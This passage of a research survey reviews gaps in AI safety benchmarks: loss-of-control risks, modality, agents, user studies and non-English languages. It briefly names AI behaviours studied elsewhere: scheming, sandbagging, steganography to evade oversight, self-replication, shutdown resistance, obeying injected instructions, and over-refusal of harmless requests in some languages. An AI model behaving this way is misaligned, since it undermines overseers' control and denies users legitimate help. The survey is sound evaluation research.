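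Including it could have changed the result a great deal, depending on the measure. Suppose a biosecurity test had 300 questions, all labeled CBRN. Adding it would raise the number of CBRN questions from 17 to 317, still less than 0.2% of the total. But CBRN's average share across benchmarks would rise from 0.004% to about 14%, moving it from one of the smallest categories to one of the largest, because one of the seven benchmarks would contain only CBRN questions.

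### What other surveys find in the same categories

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists papers on several subjects for which Bench-2-CoP has no questions. It has 7 papers under scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own long-term aim while pretending to comply. Another 9 concern sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests, and 5 concern steganography, or hiding messages or reasoning in ordinary-looking output. All three subjects bear on whether a model can evade human oversight. Three papers test whether an AI agent can replicate itself by obtaining its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), securing computing power and making a working copy.

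These are counts of papers, and a paper may report one experiment on one model or contain no test that others can reuse. Arb Research, which produces the review, spent only about two hours on each entry and largely ignores misuse, which is why the review has no heading for cyberattacks. Still, the review lists three papers on self-replication, so the zero in Bench-2-CoP does not describe the whole field.

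In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) looks directly for benchmarks on the Code's four main systemic risks. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the study, but Vanschoren is an outside expert, and the Centre's editors state that his views are neither theirs nor the Commission's. He describes cybersecurity as quite a mature field and cites Meta's CyberSecEval, which includes tests of hacking skills. He finds several efforts under way for CBRN risks, and considers the evaluation of harmful manipulation and loss of control to be at an early stage.

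| Risk | Bench-2-CoP, questions on the closest capabilities | Vanschoren's assessment | Shallow Review, papers under related headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 31 | Quite mature | No separate heading |
| CBRN | 17 | Several efforts under way | 6 on biological and chemical weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | 642 | Early stage | 13 on deception |
| Loss of control | 5 on autonomy; none on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research | Early stage | 13 on autonomy, 9 on sandbagging, 7 on scheming, 5 on steganography, 3 on self-replication |

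The low number for cyber offence in Bench-2-CoP reflects the choice of benchmarks, since ready-made tests existed elsewhere. For loss of control, the evidence suggests that tests really are scarce, though some exist. Vanschoren's example is a measure by the evaluation group METR of how long a task an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The measure is relevant to loss of control because it indicates how much a model can do unaided, but a model that can work alone for a day may still let people stop it.

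Vanschoren also suggests that existing tests fit the Code poorly because it emphasises security and misuse, while most earlier safety research dealt with the content of a model's answers, including bias. He recommends public incentives for new benchmarks on the four risks. To limit costs, he would give every model a cheap initial screening and reserve the expensive safety tests for capable models and those meant for high-risk settings.

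Bench-2-CoP supports a narrower but useful conclusion, which Prandi and colleagues state themselves. A developer that reported only the six benchmarks would have given no evidence about whether its model can evade oversight, copy itself or automate AI research, and almost none about cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those results alone cannot satisfy a regulator who applies the Code. Prandi and colleagues say they do not deny that other safety benchmarks exist. But elsewhere they write that "we have no established methods or early warning systems" for self-replication and automated AI research, a broader claim that six benchmarks, most of them general exams, cannot support. They also mention that companies commission specialised tests, often confidential ones, which no count of public questions could include.

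### TruthfulQA under two taxonomies

The reported coverage of a risk can depend heavily on which categories are counted towards it, as harmful manipulation shows. Bench-2-CoP reports coverage of the Code's four systemic risks as well as its 22 narrow categories. The Code does not specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to which risk, so specialists on the team worked out which ones could plausibly lead to each. They assigned hallucination, bias, manipulation, multimodality and misalignment to harmful manipulation. With these assignments, the paper reports coverage of 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control.

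The benchmark TruthfulQA tests for common falsehoods. In the narrow taxonomy, the judge labelled 738 of its 790 questions as hallucination and only 3 as manipulating, persuading or deceiving. Someone looking for manipulation tests in this benchmark alone would see a gap. In the taxonomy of four risks, the gap disappears because all the hallucination questions count towards harmful manipulation.

| Taxonomy | Main category for TruthfulQA | What a reader looking for manipulation would find |
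|---|---|---|
| The 22 capabilities and propensities | Tendency to hallucinate | 3 questions out of 790 |
| The four systemic risks | Harmful manipulation | At least 738 questions out of 790 |

Double counting also inflates the 88.2%. Prandi and colleagues add up the labels in the five categories and divide by the number of questions, although one question can have several labels. For TruthfulQA, this method gives 738 + 56 + 12 + 3 + 1 = 810 labels on 790 questions, or 103% coverage. Across all six benchmarks, only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, have the manipulation label itself.

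The narrow taxonomy gives the better answer here. The draft of the Code that Vanschoren used describes harmful manipulation as large-scale, targeted distortion of people's behaviour, particularly over several turns of conversation. TruthfulQA consists of isolated questions and has no target. MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money, is much closer to that description. Vanschoren lists both as relevant to harmful manipulation but still judges the area to be at an early stage, so he evidently does not assume that a risk is covered because benchmarks are listed under it.

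In the DeepMind taxonomy, TruthfulQA would most naturally be classified under misinformation and would add nothing to the coverage of human autonomy. The four systemic risks include no separate category for misinformation. Two people using these different categories to map evaluations could therefore agree on every fact about TruthfulQA and still report different gaps.

### Risks without a category

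A map can show a gap only where its taxonomy has a category. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,725 risks and types of risk from 74 documents that classify AI risks, and sorts them into 24 subdomains. The average framework covers 8 of these subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Risks from interactions between AI systems appear in 7% of frameworks, and the welfare and rights of AI systems in 3%.

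A map's categories affect which gaps it can show. The EU's list includes collusion and conflict between AI systems, so Bench-2-CoP can report that its benchmarks have no questions on them. The DeepMind taxonomy has no area for risks from interacting AI systems, so its counts by area would not show that anything was missing. Reporting a zero is more informative than leaving the risk out, even when the zero comes from a narrow set of benchmarks. However, the percentages do not measure importance. A risk may be rare in the frameworks because it is new, because researchers doubt it, or because they mention it under another name.

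Category names can also be ambiguous. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean that a model does not leak personal details from its training data, or that citizens are free from government surveillance. A map with many tests for leaks might show good coverage of privacy even if it has no tests relevant to surveillance.

One remedy is to take the categories from regulations and company policies. *AIR-Bench 2024* notes that benchmark designers often rely on earlier papers or their own intuition, which produces categories that don't match either source. It builds its taxonomy from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. It also compares three other benchmarks with this taxonomy, and the most comprehensive covered 71% of the third-level categories. The omissions included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected characteristics. Yu and colleagues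 examine *AIR-Bench 2024* as a case study.

The omission of discrimination contrasts with the 83 evaluations of representation harms in the DeepMind map, partly because the comparison covered only three benchmarks. The categories also differ, since writing an offensive stereotype is a different harm from helping an employer reject applicants unlawfully. A taxonomy based on law makes the second harm harder to overlook, but it also misses risks that the law does not cover. Yu and colleagues note that AIR-Bench 2024 documents little about risks outside its regulatory and corporate sources.

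*Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (Berman, Cooper and Deng, 2024) objects to using taxonomies to evaluate effects on society, arguing that these effects depend on the application and its setting, cannot be measured on a common scale, and reflect who holds power. If so, a study of a chatbot in one hospital covers little of a general "health" category, and adding more categories would not solve the problem. This is a good reason to distrust a category that appears covered, but a weaker reason to give up taxonomies, because a developer with a limited budget still needs some way to notice that it has tested only for bias.

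### Risks that nobody foresaw

Yu and colleagues look beyond the subject of each of their 210 benchmarks to how well people understood the risk when the benchmark was made. They sort the benchmarks with a grid called the Rumsfeld matrix, after the former US defence secretary. Its two dimensions are awareness, which is whether people who test AI for safety have the risk in mind, and understanding, which is whether anyone has evidence of how the failure happens.

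| Category | Meaning | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Testers are aware of the risk and understand it | 170 (81%) | ToxiGen, which uses fixed prompts to elicit toxic language |
| Known unknowns | Testers expect the risk but do not know what form it will take | 33 (16%) | GPTFuzz, which alters prompts automatically to find new ways past a model's safeguards |
| Unknown knowns | Other researchers understand the risk, but safety tests overlook it | 5 (2%) | CARNOVEL, which tests how models cope with conditions unlike their training data |
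| Unknown unknowns | Nobody foresaw the behaviour | 2 (1%) | LLMArena, in which several AI agents interact and may develop harmful behaviour |

Yu and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarks concentrate on failures that researchers already know how to find. The broad pattern is convincing, but the percentages are less firm than they look. They searched only for papers with the word "benchmark" and a safety term in the title or abstract. They coded benchmarks in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, at about 160, and continued to 210 as a check. This procedure, called thematic saturation, is a reasonable way to find the types of benchmark that exist, but the proportions in the sample may differ from those in the field.

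The search term matters especially for the bottom row. Benchmark designers normally have to decide in advance what to look for. Researchers who explore a model without a fixed target are less likely to call the result a benchmark, so the search is more likely to miss their work. The Shallow Review lists 57 papers under red teaming, more than under any other evaluation heading. Much red teaming looks for new ways to cause familiar failures, which would make it a search for known unknowns, but some may reveal failures that nobody expected.

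Timing also matters, because an unforeseen behaviour becomes a known one once a test reveals it. Yu and colleagues' other example of an unknown unknown is a 2023 study by Perez and others, who had language models write the test questions and found, among other things, that models flatter their users. SafetyPrompts now lists flattery among the ordinary topics of safety research, so a team that ran the same questions today would be testing for a known risk. The entry in the grid therefore depends on when the coder makes it. It also depends on whose awareness counts, since specialists in machine learning had studied unfamiliar conditions long before safety researchers took an interest.

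A map therefore cannot measure coverage of unforeseen risks, because nobody can list the risks that tests should cover. It can count past discoveries of such risks, or tests whose method allows for surprises, such as open-ended red teaming and experiments with many interacting agents. On that reading, 2 out of 210 indicates that benchmarks have seldom led to such discoveries, not that the field has covered 1% of unforeseen risks.

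Known omissions are easier to deal with because a benchmark's designers can write them down. Yu and colleagues recommend that designers state which risks each benchmark excludes and what it assumes about how people will use the model. If a benchmark tests attempts to get past a model's safeguards, for example, its designers might warn that it does not cover manipulation over several turns. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) list their known omissions.

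## Gaps in modality and in the study of real use

In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues reported that 75% of the evaluations in the first DeepMind map targeted text output, while four targeted audio and none targeted video. Most examined the AI system by itself, and studies of its users or its effects on society were rare.

### Why a text test may not carry over

The broad areas of harm are the same in every modality, but a harm can take a different form in each. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless beside a photograph of a skunk but may be harassment beside one of a group of people. Testing the caption and the photographs separately would not distinguish the two cases. Similarly, harmless footage of a military exercise can become misinformation if the soundtrack describes an invasion.

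Images also leave less room for hedging. A chatbot asked about weddings can mention several traditions, but an image generator has to show particular clothes, people and surroundings. A model that gives balanced written answers may therefore still draw the same kind of wedding every time.

One workaround is to turn speech or images into text and then apply an existing text test. Weidinger and colleagues consider this a useful first step, but a transcript loses sarcasm and doesn't show that a recording imitates a real person's voice. The conversion can also add errors. For example, if a captioning program tends to describe masked athletes as male, a test based on its captions will incorrectly measure the gender bias of the original images.

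*UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that produce both text and images, provides some evidence that safe behaviour in text doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in other modalities. In its tests, attempts to get unsafe output from GPT-5 succeeded 8.1% of the time in tasks that end in text and 33% in tasks that end in an image. Most models were safer in text, though GPT-5 was one of the two most extreme cases. The tasks also differed in other ways, so modality may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who tested only GPT-5's text would have greatly underestimated how often it could be made to produce unsafe output in tasks that end in an image.

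### What the 75% measures

The map records only the modality of a model's output, so the 75% figure includes tests that ask a model about a photograph. The share of tests that involve only text was probably lower. New multimodal tests with text output would also make the map look more text-heavy.

Still, there were too few tests for output other than text, at least among the evaluations the team knew. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms, 60 covered only text. None tested whether speech generators work equally well in different dialects, even though researchers had documented such disparities in speech recognition. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that text received more attention because text systems spread first, and they stress that nobody had shown the other modalities to be safer.

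Later general maps do not update the figure. SafetyPrompts includes only text, so it can't. Solanke records the input modalities of each benchmark in AISafetyBenchExplorer, but the paper gives no totals for them.

### Images, video and sound since 2023

The best evidence of change comes from papers that review earlier benchmarks while introducing a new one. In early 2025, *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* found that most safety datasets contained only text or only images, and few combined them. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 earlier safety benchmarks for image and video generators, of which four cover images, six cover video and one covers both. Two of the video benchmarks, SafeSora and T2VSafetyBench, are from 2024, so the DeepMind map's count of zero was soon outdated.

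None of the 11 takes sound as input or checks it as output. Eight use only text prompts, and the other three combine text with images. Jiang and colleagues call the list representative rather than complete, and chose it to show what their own benchmark adds. The list also leaves out systems that generate only speech or music. It is therefore good evidence that tests of video exist, but weaker evidence that tests of audio are still rare.

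Their own benchmark has 11,024 harmful requests for generators that produce video with sound. The requests cover all 11 combinations of two or more of text, images, audio and video. In 1,450 of them, each input is harmless by itself but the combination is harmful, as with the caption about smell. Four generators produced the intended harmful content for between 34% and 92% of the requests they received. Seedance 2.0, which has commercial safeguards, had the lowest rate, but its rate rose to 66% when a request combined text, audio and video.

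Jiang and colleagues had three experts rate all 32,592 outputs, because three AI judges were unanimous on only 62% of them and missed some harm that arose from picture and sound together. A text benchmark that a program can score by searching for a keyword takes far less work, which may help explain why audio and video evaluations have lagged behind text ones.

The new benchmark covers violence, sexual content, illegal activities, hate and politically sensitive material. It still does not test whether a generator produces worse speech in some dialects than in others, the audio problem that Weidinger and colleagues singled out.

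Researchers have also built tests for models that take several kinds of input. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) has 23,328 cases in 24 variations of text, image, video and audio input, and most models were especially vulnerable to sound and pictures together. *OutSafe-Bench* (2025) covers the same four modalities and found the highest risk scores in video for most models. These results fill a gap that the DeepMind map could not show. For example, Weidinger and colleagues' coding would have put *Omni-SafetyBench* under text because it scores the replies of language models.

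The shortage of non-text tests has therefore eased, most clearly for video. Text's share of all tests may not have fallen, though, because researchers also kept producing text tests, as the 2024 count in SafetyPrompts shows.

### AI agents

An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task, such as sending emails or running code. Its most important outputs are actions, which don't fit a scheme that sorts outputs into text, image, audio and video. The first DeepMind map used this scheme, so it couldn't show whether agent tests were lacking.

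Chatbot tests can't replace agent tests. A filter can block a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't undo a payment or recall an email once an agent has sent it. Agents also read web pages and documents that may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. A model that refuses a harmful request from its user may still follow those instructions.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found 40 safety benchmarks for agents published between April 2023 and March 2026. They searched four academic databases, followed citations and went through the proceedings of major conferences. Only two of the benchmarks date from 2023, and the number grew fastest in 2025. For agents, at least, there are many more safety tests now than when the DeepMind map was made.

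Most of these benchmarks test agents under artificial conditions. In 34 of the 40, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't hurt anyone. Four use real tools inside isolated containers, one uses a language model to imitate the tools, and one involves live systems. In 26 benchmarks, the agent has only a fixed, limited set of tools.

Realistic tests are slower and less safe to run. ToolEmu, which simulates its tools, takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. But human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures it found as real-world risks. Li and colleagues report that more realistic benchmarks tend to find more unsafe behaviour, which would mean that sandbox results understate the risk. However, the benchmarks they compare also differ in their tasks and models, so realism may not be the only cause.

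In 17 of the benchmarks, the danger comes from a malicious user or something in the agent's surroundings, while only six examine the agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. That is still more than Bench-2-CoP would suggest, since it reports zero coverage of evading human oversight.

Reviews of agents disagree about how well existing work covers interactions between agents. Li and colleagues rate the coverage of these risks as high, and in nine of their 40 benchmarks the main challenge comes from interacting agents. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) examined 22 studies in which researchers attacked agents and released code, data or other materials. Most involved a single agent, and fewer dealt with complex groups of agents, with people and agents together, or with threats that unfold over a long time. The two reviews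 selected different kinds of work, and Baek and colleagues say their findings describe only the studies they chose. A test with two cooperating agents would also count towards the nine, though it would not show much about a large network of agents.

### Capability, interaction and systemic impact

The DeepMind map's other main finding concerns its three layers of evaluation. For misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues suggest different methods at each layer, and each method has its own limitations.

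| Layer | Question about misinformation | Possible method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the system produce false content? | Check its output against reference works | False content may deceive nobody, such as a video of a cat scuba diving |
| Human interaction | Who believes the content, and under what conditions? | Run an experiment with users | Effects that build up slowly require a long study |
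| Systemic impact | Does the content damage public knowledge or trust in the media? | Study a limited release, or monitor society after a full one | It is hard to isolate the effect of AI, and the evidence may come too late |

A good result at one layer does not guarantee a good result at the next. A system could make fewer false statements than its predecessor and still mislead more people if it presented the false ones as realistic video. Experiments have found that people believe misinformation more readily in video than in text. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone uses it to support a false claim, and a test of factual accuracy would miss that.

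Weidinger and colleagues find that little work addresses the second and third layers, which they call the context gap, and that few tests go beyond text, which they call the multimodal gap. The paper's opening list of gaps swaps the explanations of these two, but the abstract by Rauh and colleagues describes both correctly.

Timing explains part of the context gap. The first map's cutoff came less than a year after ChatGPT's release, which left little time for long studies of users and even less for studies of society. The inclusion rules also contributed to the gap by excluding field research on how a police force used an older kind of AI. Weidinger and colleagues point out that companies may also have tested their products on users without publishing the results.

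### Whether researchers now study real use

Later figures suggest that tests of the system alone still dominate, although no later count repeats the three-layer coding. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of their 210 safety benchmarks (68%) rely on single-turn exchanges, which can't show how a user and a chatbot influence each other over a long conversation. Their review covered only benchmarks, so it would have missed most experiments with users.

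*Measuring What Matters* (2025) examined about 790 measures used in AI ethics. It found that 57% assess the model, 43% its output and 25% the interaction between user and output, with some measures in more than one group. The last figure does not show that the context gap has shrunk, although a quarter sounds like more than "rare". Of the 201 interaction measures, 81 concern trust, and the collection covers AI ethics in general.

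A safety evaluation can involve people without studying real use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that the people in these evaluations typically rate a model's answers for harmfulness or truthfulness, rather than trying to use them. Even if ten raters agree that some instructions look dangerous, their ratings don't show whether a novice could follow them.

Including users in a test can change its conclusions. *ChatBench* (2025) compared AI systems working alone with people using them on the same questions, and the results differed significantly across subjects and models. Those questions did not test safety, but a safety test that leaves out the user could miss the same kind of difference. A test of the system alone may also examine something other than the product people use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) warns that tests run through a programming interface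 and scored only for accuracy do not measure how consistently the finished product answers, which sources it uses or whether its safeguards hold.

Research with human participants seems to be growing. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) point to recent large experiments on emotional reliance on AI and on models that flatter their users. They also surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The researchers broadly agreed that studies of people are valuable, but said a lack of time, money and participants held them back. Those with a technical background tended to value such studies less. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, so the survey is better evidence of the obstacles than of how common each opinion is.

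Effects on society are even harder to measure, and some researchers estimate them from test results. Yu and colleagues did this for chatbots' replies to American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. But Yu and colleagues estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, mainly because they assumed that its platform reaches about 20 times as many teenagers. A benchmark alone would not have shown this difference. The estimate also depends on assumptions such as how often teenagers ask for advice, and Yu and colleagues do not present it as a count of actual harm.

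### How old findings persist

Findings about gaps are often still cited after the gaps have closed. In July 2025, *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) stated that of more than 200 known safety evaluations, "the vast majority focus on text-based systems". The number and the finding match the DeepMind map, whose revised version covers evaluations only up to December 2023. A version of Contreras's paper dated May 2026 still makes the claim in the present tense. Most evaluations may well have focused on text in 2025 too, but by then there were far more than 200, and a count from 2023 could not show how they were distributed across modalities.

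Claims that no test exists go out of date even faster, because a single new paper can refute them. In June 2026, *MCBench* stated that no dedicated safety benchmarks existed for "omni" models, which combine text, images and sound, although *Omni-SafetyBench* had appeared ten months earlier. Developers of a new benchmark have an incentive to describe the field before it as empty, and they may also have finished their literature search long before they published.

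The context gap is also still cited. Bo and colleagues write in August 2026 that safety research with human participants is rare, and they cite the 2023 DeepMind paper as evidence. But the experiments they describe as a recent increase date from 2025 and 2026, so the 2023 paper could not have included them.

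## Gaps in language and culture

Most catalogued safety tests are in English. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues list in SafetyPrompts, 113 (78.5%) contain only English, 10 contain only Chinese, and one each contains only Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French. The other 16 combine English with at least one more language. In AISafetyBenchExplorer, 165 of the 195 benchmarks (84.6%) contain only English.

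The higher figure in the newer catalogue doesn't mean that the field is becoming more English. At SafetyPrompts' rate, Solanke would have listed 153 English-only benchmarks instead of 165, and the two compilers' different choices could easily account for that difference. Both figures may also be somewhat too high. SafetyPrompts, for example, could have missed a Chinese dataset that only Chinese papers cite. But its English-only share would fall to half only if it had missed 82 datasets in other languages, which is hard to believe.

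### What "languages covered" hides

The 144 datasets in SafetyPrompts cover more than 100 languages, but only because one of them covers 106. The other 143 together cover 31. For at least 75 languages, the only test is a machine translation of English test cases.

A single benchmark's list of languages can be just as misleading. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. One of their examples is DuoGuard, a filter for harmful content. Its underlying model supports 29 languages, but its developers tested it in only four, and 81% of their starting data was English.

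Results in one language can also say little about another. Researchers usually score such filters by F1, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged items that really are harmful) and recall (R, the share of harmful items that the filter flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On RabakBench, a benchmark from Singapore, the filter WildGuard scored 79% in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2% in Tamil. Many people in Singapore use both, and an average of the two scores would not show how well the filter performs in either.

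Even within a language, most tests cover only the standard written form. Mustafa and Wu found that 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks do not account for dialect or mixing languages in a sentence. This can hide failures. In IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese and other local languages.

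Only 7 of the 27 focus on low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training models. Researchers often include Bengali in this group, though it has about 230 million native speakers.

Mustafa and Wu's judgements about dialect are approximate. A second rater scored 12 of the 37 benchmarks and gave the same score as the first only 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.43 overall and 0.21 for dialect. Mustafa and Wu then clarified the definitions and revised the scores, but did not report a new test of agreement.

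### What researchers publish about other languages

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) looked at papers instead of datasets. They searched for safety keywords in abstracts from 2020 to 2024 from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language processing. They then coded the matches by hand and discarded 28% as irrelevant, which left nearly 300 papers.

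English-only papers outnumbered those covering other languages by 5 at the start of the period and by 83 at the end. The share of papers covering other languages stayed near a quarter in 2023 and 2024, so research on other languages was growing roughly in step with the rest but not catching up. If that share is constant, the gap in the number of papers doubles whenever the field doubles. The search left out the big machine learning conferences and companies' own reports, where the proportions may differ.

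Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never name the language they study. Readers have to work it out from the examples, and may mistake a finding about English prompts for one about language models in general. The omission also makes mapping harder, since a compiler who relies on abstracts can't record a language that the paper doesn't mention.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) is a more specialised review of work on low-resource languages, particularly African ones. The team found about 1,500 records in three databases. Removing duplicates left 1,300, and a keyword filter reduced these to 242. The team then used Claude Sonnet, a language model, to select 70, and kept 50 of those. They conclude that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions and that most datasets still depend on translation.

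Lemofouet and colleagues name only three benchmarks for African languages, one of which mainly tests truthfulness. Their search terms included Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, so the low count is fairly good evidence of a real shortage. But the count depends on what qualifies as a safety benchmark. It leaves out AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, which Mustafa and Wu include. AfriHate concerns hate speech, while Lemofouet and colleagues required a focus on the safety of language models. They also considered only studies written in English.

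The list is already out of date. *AfriGuard* (October 2026) covers safety and refusals in African languages and cites another new benchmark, TukaBench.

### How far safety training carries over

The shortage of safety tests in languages other than English would matter much less if a model that learned to refuse harmful requests in English refused them equally well in every language. Safety training transfers in part. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found some evidence of this in four widely used models, but also found that they were less safe outside English. In the experiments in *The Language Barrier* (2024), safety training in a high-resource language made the model less harmful, while training in a low-resource language made little or no difference. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute such results mainly to a lack of text in a language during the model's initial training. If they are right,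 safety training in that language can't fully make up for it.

Models can also fail in opposite directions. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated seven English test sets into 11 languages and used them to test two small open models. Outside English, Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages. A test that contains only harmful requests would miss Qwen's excessive refusals.

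Excessive refusals can cut people off from a service altogether. Mustafa and Wu describe a type of filter that blocks text it classifies as statistically unusual and that stopped 87% of harmless queries in Bengali. Yet only five of their 27 safety benchmarks measure such errors systematically.

### Asking the same thing in another language

The cheapest way to test another language is to translate an English benchmark, but translation can change the test. Some translation models soften harmful requests or refuse to translate them, which weakens or removes the items that matter most. In the two test sets where Al Sahili and colleagues tracked repairs, 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed at first because of apparent refusals, missing messages or faulty formatting. Repeated attempts reduced the failures to four. Across the whole collection, 1.2% of the items they checked had passed the format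 checks but were still in English. An AI judge rated 99.6% of the translations it assessed as keeping the original meaning, but no bilingual readers confirmed this.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier project led by Google, in which 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote 8,091 questions meant to expose problems in AI systems. For each of a selection of the English questions, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Other models then wrote conversations in which an assistant followed or broke the rules. The rules and conversations were translated into African languages with Google Translate, and the final test has 2,307 conversations in ten of these languages.

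Fifteen models then judged whether the assistant had broken the rules. Eight were guardian models, which check a chatbot's conversations for harm, and seven were general-purpose models. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
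| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Mean of all 15 models | 83.5 | 66.7 | 61.7 |

Fourteen of the 15 models did worse when everything was in an African language than when it was in English. PolyGuard was the exception, but its English score was low. An English test would have overestimated how well these models can moderate conversations in Swahili or Ewe.

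The experiment is weaker evidence about culture than its origins suggest, because the English version is also based on the African experts' questions, and the best models scored over 98% on it. They could evidently handle the subject matter, so the drop probably comes from the language, translation errors, or both. To check the translations, Abdullahi and colleagues used an automatic score and had one native speaker review 20 samples in each of four languages. They discarded 1,265 of 3,572 translated pairs, including everything in Tumbuka, where almost all the translations were unusable. That was sensible, but the results therefore exclude a language that the technology may serve worst.

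*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a Korean experiment, separated language from setting more cleanly. Its 1,235 tasks, written or adapted for the study, concern threats to national security and public safety, such as weapons, terrorism and fraud. Each task pairs a harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic. The 565 tasks that mention no particular country exist in English and Korean. The other 670 exist in four versions, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (American or Korean). Bilingual translators replaced American institutions and places with Korean counterparts while keeping the intent the same.

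Each reply gets a risk score based on a checklist of harmful details:

r = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if the reply contains detail i and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ increases from 1 to 3 with the detail's severity. A refusal scores 0. If a checklist has three details with weights of 1, 2 and 3, a reply that contains only the first two scores 3/6, or 50%.

Lee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, the average risk score was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and about 4 points lower in a Korean setting than in an American one. They had expected Korean settings to weaken the models' safeguards. On the tasks that mention no country, every model except Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Pro had a lower risk score in Korean than in English.

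These results do not establish that the models are safer in Korean. Testers had refined the original prompts against American models, and translation may have made them less effective. When Lee and colleagues replaced them with short, plain requests, the average difference between the languages shrank to about 1 percentage point, but closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while open models complied 6 points more often. Some models also refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean as in English, so part of the apparent safety was excessive caution. But most models gave less harmful answers in Korean even when they did not refuse, so caution was not the only cause.

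The Korean and African studies together show that whether models are less safe outside English depends on the language, the model and how the test was made. A lower harm score on a translated benchmark may just mean that the translated prompts are weaker.

### Writing a test for local harms

A translated evaluation keeps the original list of harms, even if Korean names replace American ones. A local author can add harms that the list lacks. IndoSafety, for example, has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the state philosophy. Mustafa and Wu compared it with two widely used lists of harms, and neither list contains any of the seven.

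*Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a general filter recognises local harms. The benchmark has 400 prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin, half of them harmful and half harmless but similar. One harmful prompt spreads a local rumour that eating shrimp with lemon juice produces arsenic, and its harmless counterpart debunks the rumour. Hsu and colleagues compared IBM's Granite Guardian, a general filter, with Breeze Guard, which they trained on Taiwanese examples. The table shows F1 scores, with Breeze Guard set to reason before answering.

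| Test | Granite Guardian | Breeze Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: scams | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Taiwan: unlawful financial advice | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Taiwan: medical misinformation | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Taiwan: gender discrimination | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Taiwan: hatred of ethnic and social groups | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Taiwan: political manipulation | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Taiwan: overall | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| AegisSafetyTest (English) | 0.87 | 0.83 |
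| ToxicChat (English) | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Granite Guardian did well on AegisSafetyTest but missed most local scams. Its F1 score on the scams was 0.18, which means it caught about one in ten if it raised no false alarms. In a typical example, the scammer writes that an online order was set up for monthly instalments by mistake and that the buyer must cancel them at a cash machine. Someone who knows the trick spots it at once, but the message contains no threats or insults for a general filter to detect.

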